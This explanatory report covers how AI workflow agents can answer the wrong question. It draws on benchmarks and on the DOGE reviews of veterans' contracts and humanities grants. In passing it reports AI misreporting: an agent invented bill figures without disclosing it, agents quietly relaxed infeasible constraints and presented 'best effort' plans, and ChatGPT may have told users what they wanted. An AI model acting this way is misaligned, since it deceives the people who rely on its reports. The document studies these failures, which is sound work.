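# Autonomous AI agents in knowledge work: delegating analysis, and how it can answer the wrong question

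## What workflow agents do, and what it means to answer the wrong question

A workflow agent is an AI system that uses tools and files to carry out a multi-step task, choosing the steps itself, and returns a finished product. That product is often an analysis, such as a comparison of suppliers, a sales forecast or a review of contracts that ends with a recommendation. The person who delegates the work writes a brief, which is everything the agent receives about the task, including the goal, the limits, the data and the form of the result. A reviewer checks the finished work, and the decision owner then acts on it and is accountable for the outcome. In a small team, one person may fill all three roles.

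Agents of this kind became ordinary office software in 2026. Google launched one that can write and run code and work inside applications such as Gmail, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). Microsoft added Autopilot to its Copilot range in November, as Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked companies how they use agents for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study commissioned by the Australian government. They found that, internally, companies mostly use agents where a person can review the output or, for code, a program can verify it.

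A person doing that kind of review can confirm that every figure and source is correct and still pass along a report that answers a question that doesn't help with the decision.

### From brief to finished report

A chatbot answers one message at a time, and the user reads each reply, judges it and writes the next message. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) calls this a request–response pattern and contrasts it with an agent, which carries out these steps without a person.

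Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, does the planning. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as opening a file or running a program, and feeds the outcome back to the model as new input. "Planning" here means producing text that would count as planning if a person had written it.

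If the brief comes with a folder of spreadsheets, the agent lists the files, opens a few and writes a short program to join them. When the program returns an error, the agent corrects it and runs it again. It then computes the results, draws the charts and writes a report around them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of agents and hired professionals doing the same 16 office tasks. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slide design, and averaged about 34 steps per task. On tasks that both completed, the agents needed 88.3% less time than the professionals. They also failed much more often, but they ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Much stronger models have since come out, so that failure rate is a poor guide to current agents.

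An agent does much of its work before the person who delegated the task reads anything. Many of its steps decide how the analysis is done, such as which customers to include, what period to cover, and what measure to use. In a chat, the user would see these choices as they were made and could object, but an agent's user sees them only in the finished report, if the report mentions them at all.

### A sound answer of little use

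Suppose a subscription company loses 10,000 customers a month, and a manager asks a workflow agent which discount would best reduce cancellations. The agent compares several discounts using a sound method, calculates correctly and recommends one. But 6,000 of the lost customers had subscriptions that lapsed because their card expired or their bank refused the charge. They never decided to leave, and a discount wouldn't fix the failed payments. Even if the recommended discount stopped every deliberate cancellation, the company would still lose 6,000 customers a month.

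The frame of an analysis is the question it answers, its measure of success, its scope and the options it compares. In the invented case, the question is which discount works best, the measure is the number of cancellations, the scope is customers whose decision depends on price, and the options are all discounts. In another possible frame, the question is what would most reduce the monthly loss of customers, and the options include repeated payment attempts and reminders to update a card. Usually part of the frame comes from the brief and the agent fills in the rest.

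A framing failure is an analysis whose frame does not serve the decision it was meant for, however well the agent carried it out. Because the definition depends on the decision, a reviewer cannot identify a framing failure from the report alone. If another team at the company were already repairing the card payments, and the manager had only the discount left to choose, the same report would be a good one.

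*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), which tests whether language models recognise what kind of problem a professional situation presents, gives an example from company acquisitions. A buyer makes an offer with a 48-hour deadline and a 60-day exclusivity clause. Models tend to respond by valuing the company on its expected cash flows, a standard method that they may apply without error. An experienced adviser would consider the terms first, because a buyer who is in such a hurry and wants to keep rivals away probably believes the company is worth more than the offer. AI systems have also made framing errors in real work, including reviews of veterans' contracts and humanities grants.

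A framing choice is a point in an analysis where several options are defensible and the choice can change the conclusion. The subscription company could rank discounts by customers kept or by revenue kept, and a deep discount might rank high on the first measure and low on the second. Neither ranking is a mistake, but the decision owner would still want to know that the agent had chosen between them.

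### Why checking facts and sums does not find it

Two other kinds of fault are easier to find. An execution error is a mistake in carrying out the analysis within its frame, such as using the wrong formula or table. In the office tasks that Wang and colleagues recorded, agents sometimes computed the wrong thing because they grouped data by date when the instructions did not ask for it. Fabrication means inventing facts, figures or sources. One agent in the same study could not read the numbers on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and delivered them in a tidy spreadsheet, without mentioning the problem even in its working notes.

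A reviewer can find either fault by checking a total against a recalculation, or a figure in the spreadsheet against the bill. This requires patience and access to the data, but no opinion about the decision. Fabrication takes more work to detect because it can look like careful research. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) has a category for invented methods, data and case stories that mimic scholarly rigour. No one can spot these by their style, so someone has to check the source.

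A reviewer who does all of this with the discount report will find that the recalculated savings match, every figure traces back to the company's own data, and every source exists. The number 6,000 need not appear anywhere, since a comparison of discounts does not require a breakdown of losses by cause. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to look beyond the report's framing and consider what the company is trying to decide and what else causes it to lose customers. Maloo makes the same point about professional work in general. A misframed analysis reads as competent, and spot-checks and tests of the numbers do not reveal the flaw. In that benchmark, models that failed the core requirement of a task still met roughly half of the other criteria, so an analysis of the wrong problem can still contain a good deal of sound work.

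*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this split in operations research, the mathematics of planning such things as routes, stocks and schedules. It gave agents 31 problems from paid consulting projects, with the original client materials, and compared the results with the solutions that clients had accepted from human experts. When an agent's plan satisfied all of the client's constraints, its quality was 97% to 101% of the experts' level, depending on the model. Satisfying the constraints was the harder part. For nine of the eleven models, the largest category of error was in how the agent had set the problem up, rather than in later programming or delivery.

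Only some errors of that sort are framing failures. A wrong objective changes the question itself, while a forgotten constraint is closer to an execution error. A program can correctly implement a mistaken formulation, and better programming would not fix the mistake. Unlike offices, the researchers also had a hidden checker for each problem, written by experts who already knew what the client needed.

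### The error of the third kind

The idea is much older than AI agents. Statistics students learn about two kinds of error, reporting an effect that does not exist and missing one that does. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", and blamed it mainly on poor communication between the statistician and the client. Management scholars Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined it as the probability of solving the wrong problem instead of the right one, and *Management of Type III Error in Problem Identification* brought the idea to practising managers. According to the statistics magazine Significance, the statistician George Box made a related distinction between the big approximation, which lies between the real problem and the problem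 one writes down, and the small one, which lies in solving the written problem. A framing failure is an error of the third kind in an analysis, and what follows uses the newer term because it identifies the part that went wrong.

In one of Kimball's cases, an implausible result exposed such an error. An engineer was measuring particles with a method that could not detect the smallest ones. He showed a busy statistician a list of sizes and asked how to estimate the average and spread when part of the sample is missing. The statistician gave him a paper on that subject. But the list was not a sample. The engineer's method fixed each size in advance and measured what percentage of the particles was larger, which calls for a different kind of analysis. When the engineer found that one of his results fell far outside the range of a table in the paper, he checked his arithmetic, found no mistake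 and went back to ask. Checking the numbers can expose a wrong question if it happens to produce an absurd result, but the discount report contains no such result.

### Strategic recognition and trust

Kimball expected the consultant to prevent these errors through preparation, patience and persistent questioning. When a workflow agent takes the consultant's place, we want to know whether it can do the same. We call this ability strategic recognition. It means being able to tell which decision a piece of work is for, which question would serve that decision, and when findings show that the question should change.

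In the subscription case, the company is deciding how to stop losing customers. A useful question for that decision is what causes the losses, and which of them the company can prevent most cheaply. If the agent starts by comparing discounts, as the brief instructs, and finds the failed payments in the data halfway through, recognition means telling the manager about them before refining the comparison.

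An agent may try to find out what a client needs before starting work but seldom ask again once results come in. In the operations research tasks of Wang and colleagues, agents could question a simulated client at any time. Depending on the model, they asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any code to solve the problem. For some models, though, the few later questions were more likely to settle a concrete problem.

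Strategic recognition is not an established technical term in AI research, but it has an earlier use in management. In *Strategic Dissonance*, Robert Burgelman and Andy Grove, then the chief executive of Intel, used it to mean senior managers' realisation that the basic conditions of an industry have changed (Stanford GSB, 1996). This report uses the term in a narrower sense that concerns a single piece of work.

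Trust also needs a definition, since people often speak of trusting AI in general. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent can carry out a task in line with explicit constraints and implicit intent. The discount report meets the explicit constraints but not the implicit intent. A more practical definition for someone deciding whether to delegate work is that trusting an agent means relying on it for a given task, under given checks. A company might reasonably trust an agent to compare discounts if an analyst reruns the figures. It should hesitate to trust the same agent, under the same check, to explain why customers leave, because rerunning the figures would not reveal a cause that the analysis had left out.

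How much a company can rely on a set of checks depends on their catch rate, the share of framing failures they find before anyone makes the decision. This rate is hard to measure. Kimball observed that errors of the third kind become known only when they are corrected, and supposed that there must be many more. A company that found two framing failures last year does not know how many its agents produced in total.

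## Two documented cases: veterans' contracts and humanities grants

Organisations seldom publish the instructions they give AI systems, so outsiders can rarely compare the question the AI received with the decision someone had to make. Two US government reviews from 2025 are exceptions. The programmer behind a review of veterans' contracts published his code, and a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants made public the prompt, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the people who used them. In both cases the AI work came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending.

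Neither review used a workflow agent. In each, a person chose the question, wrote fixed instructions, and sent them to a language model repeatedly, each time with a different document or description. The model could not open other files or find out what the review was for, and it was older than the models behind today's agents. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how well an agent would choose a question, but better evidence of what can happen when someone chooses a bad one and a model applies it a thousand times.

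### A script for 76,000 contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans, and it buys many services from private companies. In February 2025 an executive order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA had 76,000 contracts by its own count. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said the aim of the review was to ensure that each contract benefits veterans and is a good use of taxpayers' money.

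Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work on 17 March and used AI to help write the first version of a review script, which he finished the next day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the contracts the script had flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing.

The script first had the model extract details from each contract, such as its number and total value. In a second pass, the model judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica reported that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract.

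Lavingia's main instruction was to mark as "munchable" anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". He also listed tasks that VA staff could supposedly take over from contractors, and told the model to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He left several important terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultant", and didn't tell the model how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

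The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including several for internet service at VA offices. For one of these, the reason in the model's output was that internet service is "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that staff could probably provide it themselves. The model also flagged part of the VA's purchasing system.

### Which faults came from the question

The internet result is a reasonable answer to Lavingia's question, since an internet connection does not treat patients. But the department had to decide which contracts it could do without, and a hospital needs the internet. A stronger model or the full text of the contract would not necessarily have prevented this framing failure. In another case, the model described some compliance services as essential to accurate medical records and billing, but still flagged them as a "soft service". Its own answer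 included the reason to keep the contract, but that reason was irrelevant under the criterion it had been given.

The instruction about work that staff could do in-house, which accounted for more than 500 of the flagged contracts, had a similar defect. Bringing work in-house saves money only if there are people to do it at a lower cost, but the VA had a hiring freeze and a goal of cutting around 80,000 jobs. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies governments' use of AI, told ProPublica that some of the listed services are cheaper to buy from contractors, and that taking them over could draw staff away from patients. Lavingia conceded that outside companies might do some of the jobs better.

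The ceiling lift case, by contrast, was an execution error. Hospital staff use these lifts to move patients during care, and the maintenance contract called them "critical safety devices for employees and patients", so it had a good claim to survive by Lavingia's own criterion. But the model returned "not found" for every detail of the contract, then assumed that the services were administrative and marked the contract as munchable. In answering the question it was given, it reached a conclusion that its information did not support. Showing it the relevant passage, or having it set aside contracts whose details it could not find, might have fixed the problem without changing the question.

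The model got contract values wrong on a much larger scale, listing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica called these figures hallucinations, a term that covers both misreading and invention. Some of the wrong values in the review had ordinary causes, such as an outdated version of a contract or an irrelevant number on the page, which makes them execution errors. Any figure with no source in the document would be a fabrication. Either way, the error was easy to find because the same value appeared about 1,100 times, the entries would add up to about $37 billion, and a public database listed the correct amounts. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected such errors, but correcting all of them would still have left the internet contracts on the list.

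Fabricated references can be checked in the same way. In October 2025, the consultancy Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report worth about A$440,000, written for the Australian government about the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte supplied a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI tool, and the government department said that the recommendations had not changed. Correcting the references did not establish whether the report had examined the right question.

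### What the VA did with the list

Lavingia put the contracts his script had marked as munchable at the top of a list, gave it to VA employees and expected them to vet it. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica, and he said no contract ended without human review. Kasperowicz defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent". He said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

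If the vetting worked as they described, a crude first sort might do little harm, because a reviewer would spend some time on a wrongly flagged contract and then take it off the list. The evidence on the vetting is thin and mixed. Many VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, some staff had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, about two sentences. Those conditions may have changed by the time reviewers received his list, but if they had not, a reviewer would have had little room to explain why a hospital needs a service that is not itself medical care.

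The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall. ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them on the DOGE list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop better cancer treatments and another for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Being on the list does not prove that the list caused the cancellation. Because the VA had not released a full account of what it cancelled, no one outside the department can calculate what share of the 2,000 listed contracts the reviewers saved.

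### One question about 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, teaching and public programmes in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In January 2025 executive orders directed agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants related to DEI and funding for what the administration called "gender ideology". NEH staff rated how strongly each grant awarded since January 2021 related to these subjects, and marked many as not applicable.

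According to federal judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review in March. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Fox wanted to find more grants to terminate among those the staff had rated not applicable, and he used ChatGPT to look for reasons.

Fox asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add a short explanation, all in under 120 characters. He submitted 1,162 grant descriptions this way, according to court exhibits that the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, put online. ChatGPT received only the brief description of each project from a spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh did not consult the applications or the projects' websites. Fox did not define DEI,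 and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

Almost any humanities project relates to culture, history or identity, so a question with the words "at all" was likely to produce many positive answers. ChatGPT returned "Yes" for a plan to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, with the explanation that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also returned "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. A discussion series about Chinese American veterans received a "Yes", but a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature received a "No", on the grounds that it focused on veterans.

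Some of these answers would be wrong under any sensible definition of DEI, which makes them execution errors. For many others, no one can tell whether ChatGPT made a mistake, because Fox had given it no standard to meet. McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to terminate grants, and supplied them. That is plausible, but it is a judge's inference, not a test result, and the West Texas answer shows that ChatGPT did not always agree.

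Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to terminate and combined them with the staff's ratings. ACLS noted that he listed as a DEI grant any grant the staff had flagged as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that officials had marked as related to DEI and terminated on that basis alone. Because the lists had two sources, this figure does not show how many times ChatGPT answered "Yes". In total, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in early April 2025.

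### A reviewer without the power to stop it

The lists went to Michael McDonald, who knew the field. He was the NEH's acting chairman, and by law the chairman awards its grants. No one told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he noticed that some of them showed no connection between the project and DEI. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that those projects should keep their funding, while acknowledging that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

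The check found at least part of the problem before the terminations took effect, but it made no difference because the people who had written the question were in practice responsible for the decision. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could point to a case in which he had read an explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

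Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant recipients sued. On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment by penalising grant recipients for their viewpoints, and the Fifth by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex as criteria. She also ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to rescind the termination notices but did not require it to pay out the money immediately.

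McMahon rejected the government's argument that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so she held that "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who submits a brief full of invented cases and blames the software. Her reasoning concerns a government's duties under the US Constitution and does not settle who is liable when a private company acts on an AI system's analysis.

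By the end of June the NEH had begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). The government also appealed. ACLS told grant recipients that the ruling remained binding during the appeal and urged them to apply for reinstatement by 13 July. An appeal can overturn the legal conclusions, but the main facts about the prompt are undisputed because the government admitted that Fox had used it without defining DEI.

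### Wrong question or intended policy

Whether either review was a framing failure depends on what the officials were trying to decide. For the veterans' contracts, this is mostly clear from their own statements. Kasperowicz said the VA wanted to keep what benefits veterans, and Lavingia said he did not want to cut contracts whose loss would make the department less efficient. A test of direct patient care serves neither aim, so by their account the review was framed wrongly.

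Some evidence suggests that the people directing the work mainly wanted a long list of possible cuts. ProPublica found that all the prompt's clarifications about past errors dealt with cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia recalled that a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not "aggressive enough". If so, the script gave them what they wanted, which would explain why no one corrected the question after it produced results such as the internet contracts. The list would still be no more useful to the VA staff who had to decide what their hospitals could lose.

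The humanities case looks much more like a policy that officials carried out as they intended. On the day he first met the NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden administration with about $322 million unspent. McDonald understood that the aim was a "clean slate". Officials spared only about 40 grants from those years, and the figures in McMahon's ruling imply that they terminated more than 340 without marking them as DEI. Fox also stood by several of ChatGPT's answers under oath. He agreed, for example, that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the years after the Civil War, counted as DEI because it focused on one race. A question that almost any project could fail would suit someone who wanted to cancel nearly everything.

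Even with better wording, the same question could not have helped the NEH make the decision it could lawfully make. A careful definition of DEI might have kept the Boston Pops recordings off the list of marked grants, but it would still have singled out projects for their viewpoint, which McMahon held that the government may not do. Under the law that governs the NEH, the question for a grant already awarded is whether the recipient has substantially failed to fulfil the grant's purpose. DOGE never asked this question, which would have required looking at what each recipient had done with the money.

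## How an agent comes to answer the wrong question

In the two government reviews, a person wrote a poor question and the model applied it. A workflow agent can also start from a reasonable brief and change the question as it works. It may fill a gap with a guess, adopt a mistaken belief from the brief, or measure something easier than what the manager meant. It may also miss an unwritten constraint, or present a solution to a problem that can't be solved. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers know the right answer in advance, because in ordinary work nobody records the question the agent should have answered.

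### Filling a gap with an assumption

Suppose a manager asks for the average delay of late deliveries but doesn't say when a delivery counts as late. The agent could look for a definition in the company's files, ask the manager, or choose one itself. If it chooses two days, that threshold goes into its code and every later result depends on it. The report gives an average for "late deliveries" to one decimal place, and may mention the two-day threshold only in a footnote or not at all.

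In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested whether agents notice gaps of this kind. They took 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half in programming and half in answering questions from databases. Specialists then planted 1,131 gaps, or "blockers", usually three to five per task. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as the time limit in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", a region that users define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

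The agents could ask for help through a tool that stood in for a well-informed colleague. A second language model compared each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targeted one of them, the tool returned the missing information, and otherwise it returned "irrelevant question". An agent had to resolve every blocker to pass, and the researchers dropped any task that models passed more than 5% of the time without the tool, so agents could rarely pass by guessing.

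Most of the blockers appear only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not open the database, it found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had full access. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of the blockers. The agents in the operations research tests described earlier asked nearly all their questions before starting.

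Asking about everything would find more gaps but waste the manager's time, so the benchmark scores both sides. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Ask-F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of the blockers. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4 out of 50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is (2 × 0.08 × 0.80) / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would make the agent look far more useful than it is.

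Trinh and colleagues ran each model with all the missing information supplied, and again with only the tool. The table gives the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent decides what to ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, agent decides what to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
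| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The models could do the work once they had the facts, but they didn't ask for enough of them. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7% of the blockers and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2%. Claude's Ask-F1 of 57.5% was the highest in either domain. Gemini resolved almost as many blockers as Claude, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant. On programming tasks, no model resolved more than 36.2% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues think the rate was lower there because general programming practice offers a plausible default for almost any gap, whereas an undefined business term is easier to notice.

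Several newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT 6 Astra had 65.3 and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0. The ranking does not label its scores, but for several older models they match the percentage of all 300 tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 in the ranking but only 24 in the original results, so the test may have changed, and it is safer to compare new and old models within the ranking. The best score there is about twice that of Opus 4.6, though Mistral Large 4, also a new entry, has only 35.3. Without full-information results for the new models, it is impossible to tell how many of their remaining failures come from not asking.

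According to Scale Labs, the agents' instructions also described the human collaborator and told them to use the tool to ask about anything they could not resolve from the files.

These figures do not predict how often an office agent will go wrong. The specialists planted only gaps that nobody could fill by guessing, while an ordinary brief leaves out many things an agent can safely fill in. Each blocker also has a single correct answer, which the researchers fixed in advance. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent notices a missing definition, but gives little evidence of whether it would notice that the whole analysis serves no purpose.

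### Accepting a false premise

A complete brief can still contain a mistaken assumption. Suppose a manager writes that customers are leaving because of the price and asks for the best discount. An agent that accepts this explanation will work out the discount without checking why customers are leaving. The introduction to its report will then repeat the manager's belief, which will look like a finding of the analysis.

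BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, asks 100 questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. Three language models judge whether each answer clearly rejects the question, raises doubts but goes along with it, or treats it as valid. In spring 2026, the evaluation platform Arena reported results for 88 model configurations, and the share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%. These results predate models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT 6 Astra.

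A model can notice the problem and still score low. A critique of the test's method, *BullshitBench v2*, examined 8,000 responses and found that the scoring heavily rewards a clear refusal to engage. A model that recognised the nonsense and tried to work out what the user might have meant would lose points, though many managers would prefer that reply.

False premises in real questions are harder to notice. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from a Reddit forum, 500 with a false premise and 500 without, to test whether a model's confidence drops when the premise is false. Confidence barely separated the two groups in the five models tested, scoring 0.49 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directly asking a model to check the premise helped a little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, rated the sound questions at 0.93 on average and the flawed ones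 at 0.84.

Longer reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), models with reasoning switched on left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the wording strongly implied that the claim was true. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open models supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model's reasoning included some expression of uncertainty. A manager who reads only the final answer may never see that uncertainty.

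Framing failures often come from questions that contain no false statement. "Which discount would best reduce cancellations?", for example, assumes that a discount is the way to keep the subscription company's customers. *XYBench* (2026) calls this a procedural presumption, a belief about how to break a problem down or which method serves the goal, and notes that fact-checking cannot detect it. Most earlier tests of false premises deal with factual errors. A model that does well on those tests, or on tests that use nonsensical questions, might still compare discounts without mentioning failed card payments.

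A true statement can mislead an agent that assumes it is relevant to the question. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database question with a brief containing a warning that some identifiers in the data were damaged. The warning applied to other questions about the same data, but an agent that had already found the correct answer took it as a sign of an error and reported a wrong answer instead. Without the warning, the agent answered correctly in two of five attempts.

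### Measuring something easier

Managers ask about things like loyal customers or good schools, which seldom have their own column in a database. The agent has to turn the phrase into something a program can compute, and the first workable measure may not be what the manager meant. The report will usually still label the agent's number with the manager's phrase.

Trinh and colleagues examined failed attempts and found clear cases of the agent answering the wrong question. In one task, GPT-5.4 was asked for mentorship badges, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another, it had to identify "stable economic conditions" and chose a column called "economic_resilience", although the documentation it had been given stated that the live database had no such column.

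The human professionals in the comparison by Wang and colleagues often reread the instructions during a long task. Rereading might catch a dropped word before it affects the result. The researchers suggest that it helps people avoid false assumptions, but also that people may reread simply because they can't remember all the details.

An agent can also compute the wrong measure by averaging within groups first and then averaging the results. Suppose one book has 100 reviews with an average of 4 stars, and another has a single review with 5 stars. The average of the two book averages is 4.5, but the average of all 101 reviews is about 4.01. An agent tested by Ma and colleagues averaged the book averages when the question called for the average of the reviews.

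Their benchmark has 104 questions about deliberately messy data spread over several databases. The best of three agents, which ran on GPT-5.5, answered fewer than six in ten correctly on a single attempt. The researchers had GPT-5 classify a sample of 196 failed attempts by cause. Among those that ended in a wrong answer, it attributed 57% to faulty implementation, such as a search pattern that picked up the wrong digits. It attributed 31% to a plan that could not have produced the right answer even if carried out perfectly, and 11% to the wrong choice of data.

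The split is approximate. GPT-5.4 did the same classification and found 44% implementation errors and 42% planning errors. A researcher who checked 30 of GPT-5's classifications fully agreed with 20. Under either classification, a large minority of the wrong answers still came from computing the wrong thing.

In the operations research tests, by contrast, errors in setting up the problem were the most common kind for most models. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. In those tests, the agent had to derive the problem from a client's documents, whereas Ma and colleagues gave it a precise question with one correct answer. They left out open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because these have no single answer to grade against. Such questions leave an agent the most room to choose how to frame the problem, so the 31% cannot be used to estimate how often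 framing fails in office work.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to such work in *AlphaEval*. They collected 94 tasks from seven companies, including investment research, purchasing and the screening of job applicants, and kept the requirements as vague as the companies had left them. They ran six models in four commercial agent products. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100. Stronger models have since appeared, so the kinds of failure the paper describes are now more useful than its scores.

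In purchasing tasks, agents tended to optimise properties of a system, such as price and power consumption, separately. A slightly more expensive component can lower the total cost because it needs less cooling, but an agent that looks for the cheapest version of each part will miss that saving. The resulting plans cost 26% more on average than the best ones, even though each part may look cheap.

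When an agent substitutes one measure for another, its report sometimes contradicts itself. In investment reports, Lu and colleagues found the total market given as $50 billion in the summary and $80 billion in the detailed analysis. Some reports also estimated that a company could win more of the market than it could serve. The researchers attribute these contradictions to the lack of any consistency check across a long document, but an agent could also produce them by changing what it counts as "the market" partway through. In either case, the investor cannot tell which figure answers the question. If a report used the wrong definition throughout, there would be no contradiction to alert the investor to the error.

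Agents may also respond to the literal wording of a question and miss its purpose. In one study, which used transcripts of meetings with startup founders, an investor asked about the team's background to find out whether the founders suited the market. No model reliably recognised the purpose of such questions, and agents wrote about the founders' backgrounds instead.

### Missing a constraint that no one wrote down

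People often leave out of a brief what seems obvious to them. When Wang and colleagues asked for a company web page, two of the three professionals made a version that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made one that worked only on a laptop. The instructions did not mention phones, but the professionals probably knew from experience that clients expect a page to work on them.

Lu and colleagues found the same problem in purchasing tasks based on real requirements, where agents optimised the stated objective but broke constraints that the document only implied. Ignoring a constraint can make a plan look better than it is, because the best achievable result without the constraint is never worse and is often cheaper. A manager who compares two plans on cost may therefore choose the one that ignores a requirement.

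These constraints can be hard to find even for people who are looking for them. The researchers spent about a month with each company and met its staff at least weekly. One company that handles clinical trial data first described its need as "converting Word documents to JSON", a format that programs can read. The researchers learned in later meetings that the work involved identifying the phases of a trial, extracting the rules that trigger each step, matching them to form fields and checking the result against further constraints. An agent given only the first description could have converted every document correctly and still delivered something the company couldn't use.

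Sometimes the brief omits a constraint that is written down elsewhere. A clinical trial protocol, for example, may allow a lower dose only after a safety assessment that requires 48 hours of observation. Agents correctly calculated that a patient needed a lower dose but overlooked the assessment. This is closer to an execution error, since the rule was available and a reviewer could find it by reading the protocol. If a rule is unwritten and known only to staff, the reviewer has to be someone who knows it.

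### Delivering a best effort when no solution exists

Suppose a manager wants equipment that meets a technical standard and costs no more than $10,000, but the cheapest equipment that meets the standard costs $12,000. The agent should report that nothing meets both requirements, so that the manager can decide whether to raise the budget or lower the standard. It might instead propose a $9,800 system that falls slightly short of the standard, which answers an easier question and makes that decision for the manager.

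Lu and colleagues gave agents purchasing problems with requirements that no combination of products could satisfy. In most responses, the agents relaxed constraints without saying so and presented a "best effort" solution instead of declaring the problem infeasible. Such a plan lists items, prices and totals just as a valid one would, so a reviewer has to check it against every original requirement to find the fault.

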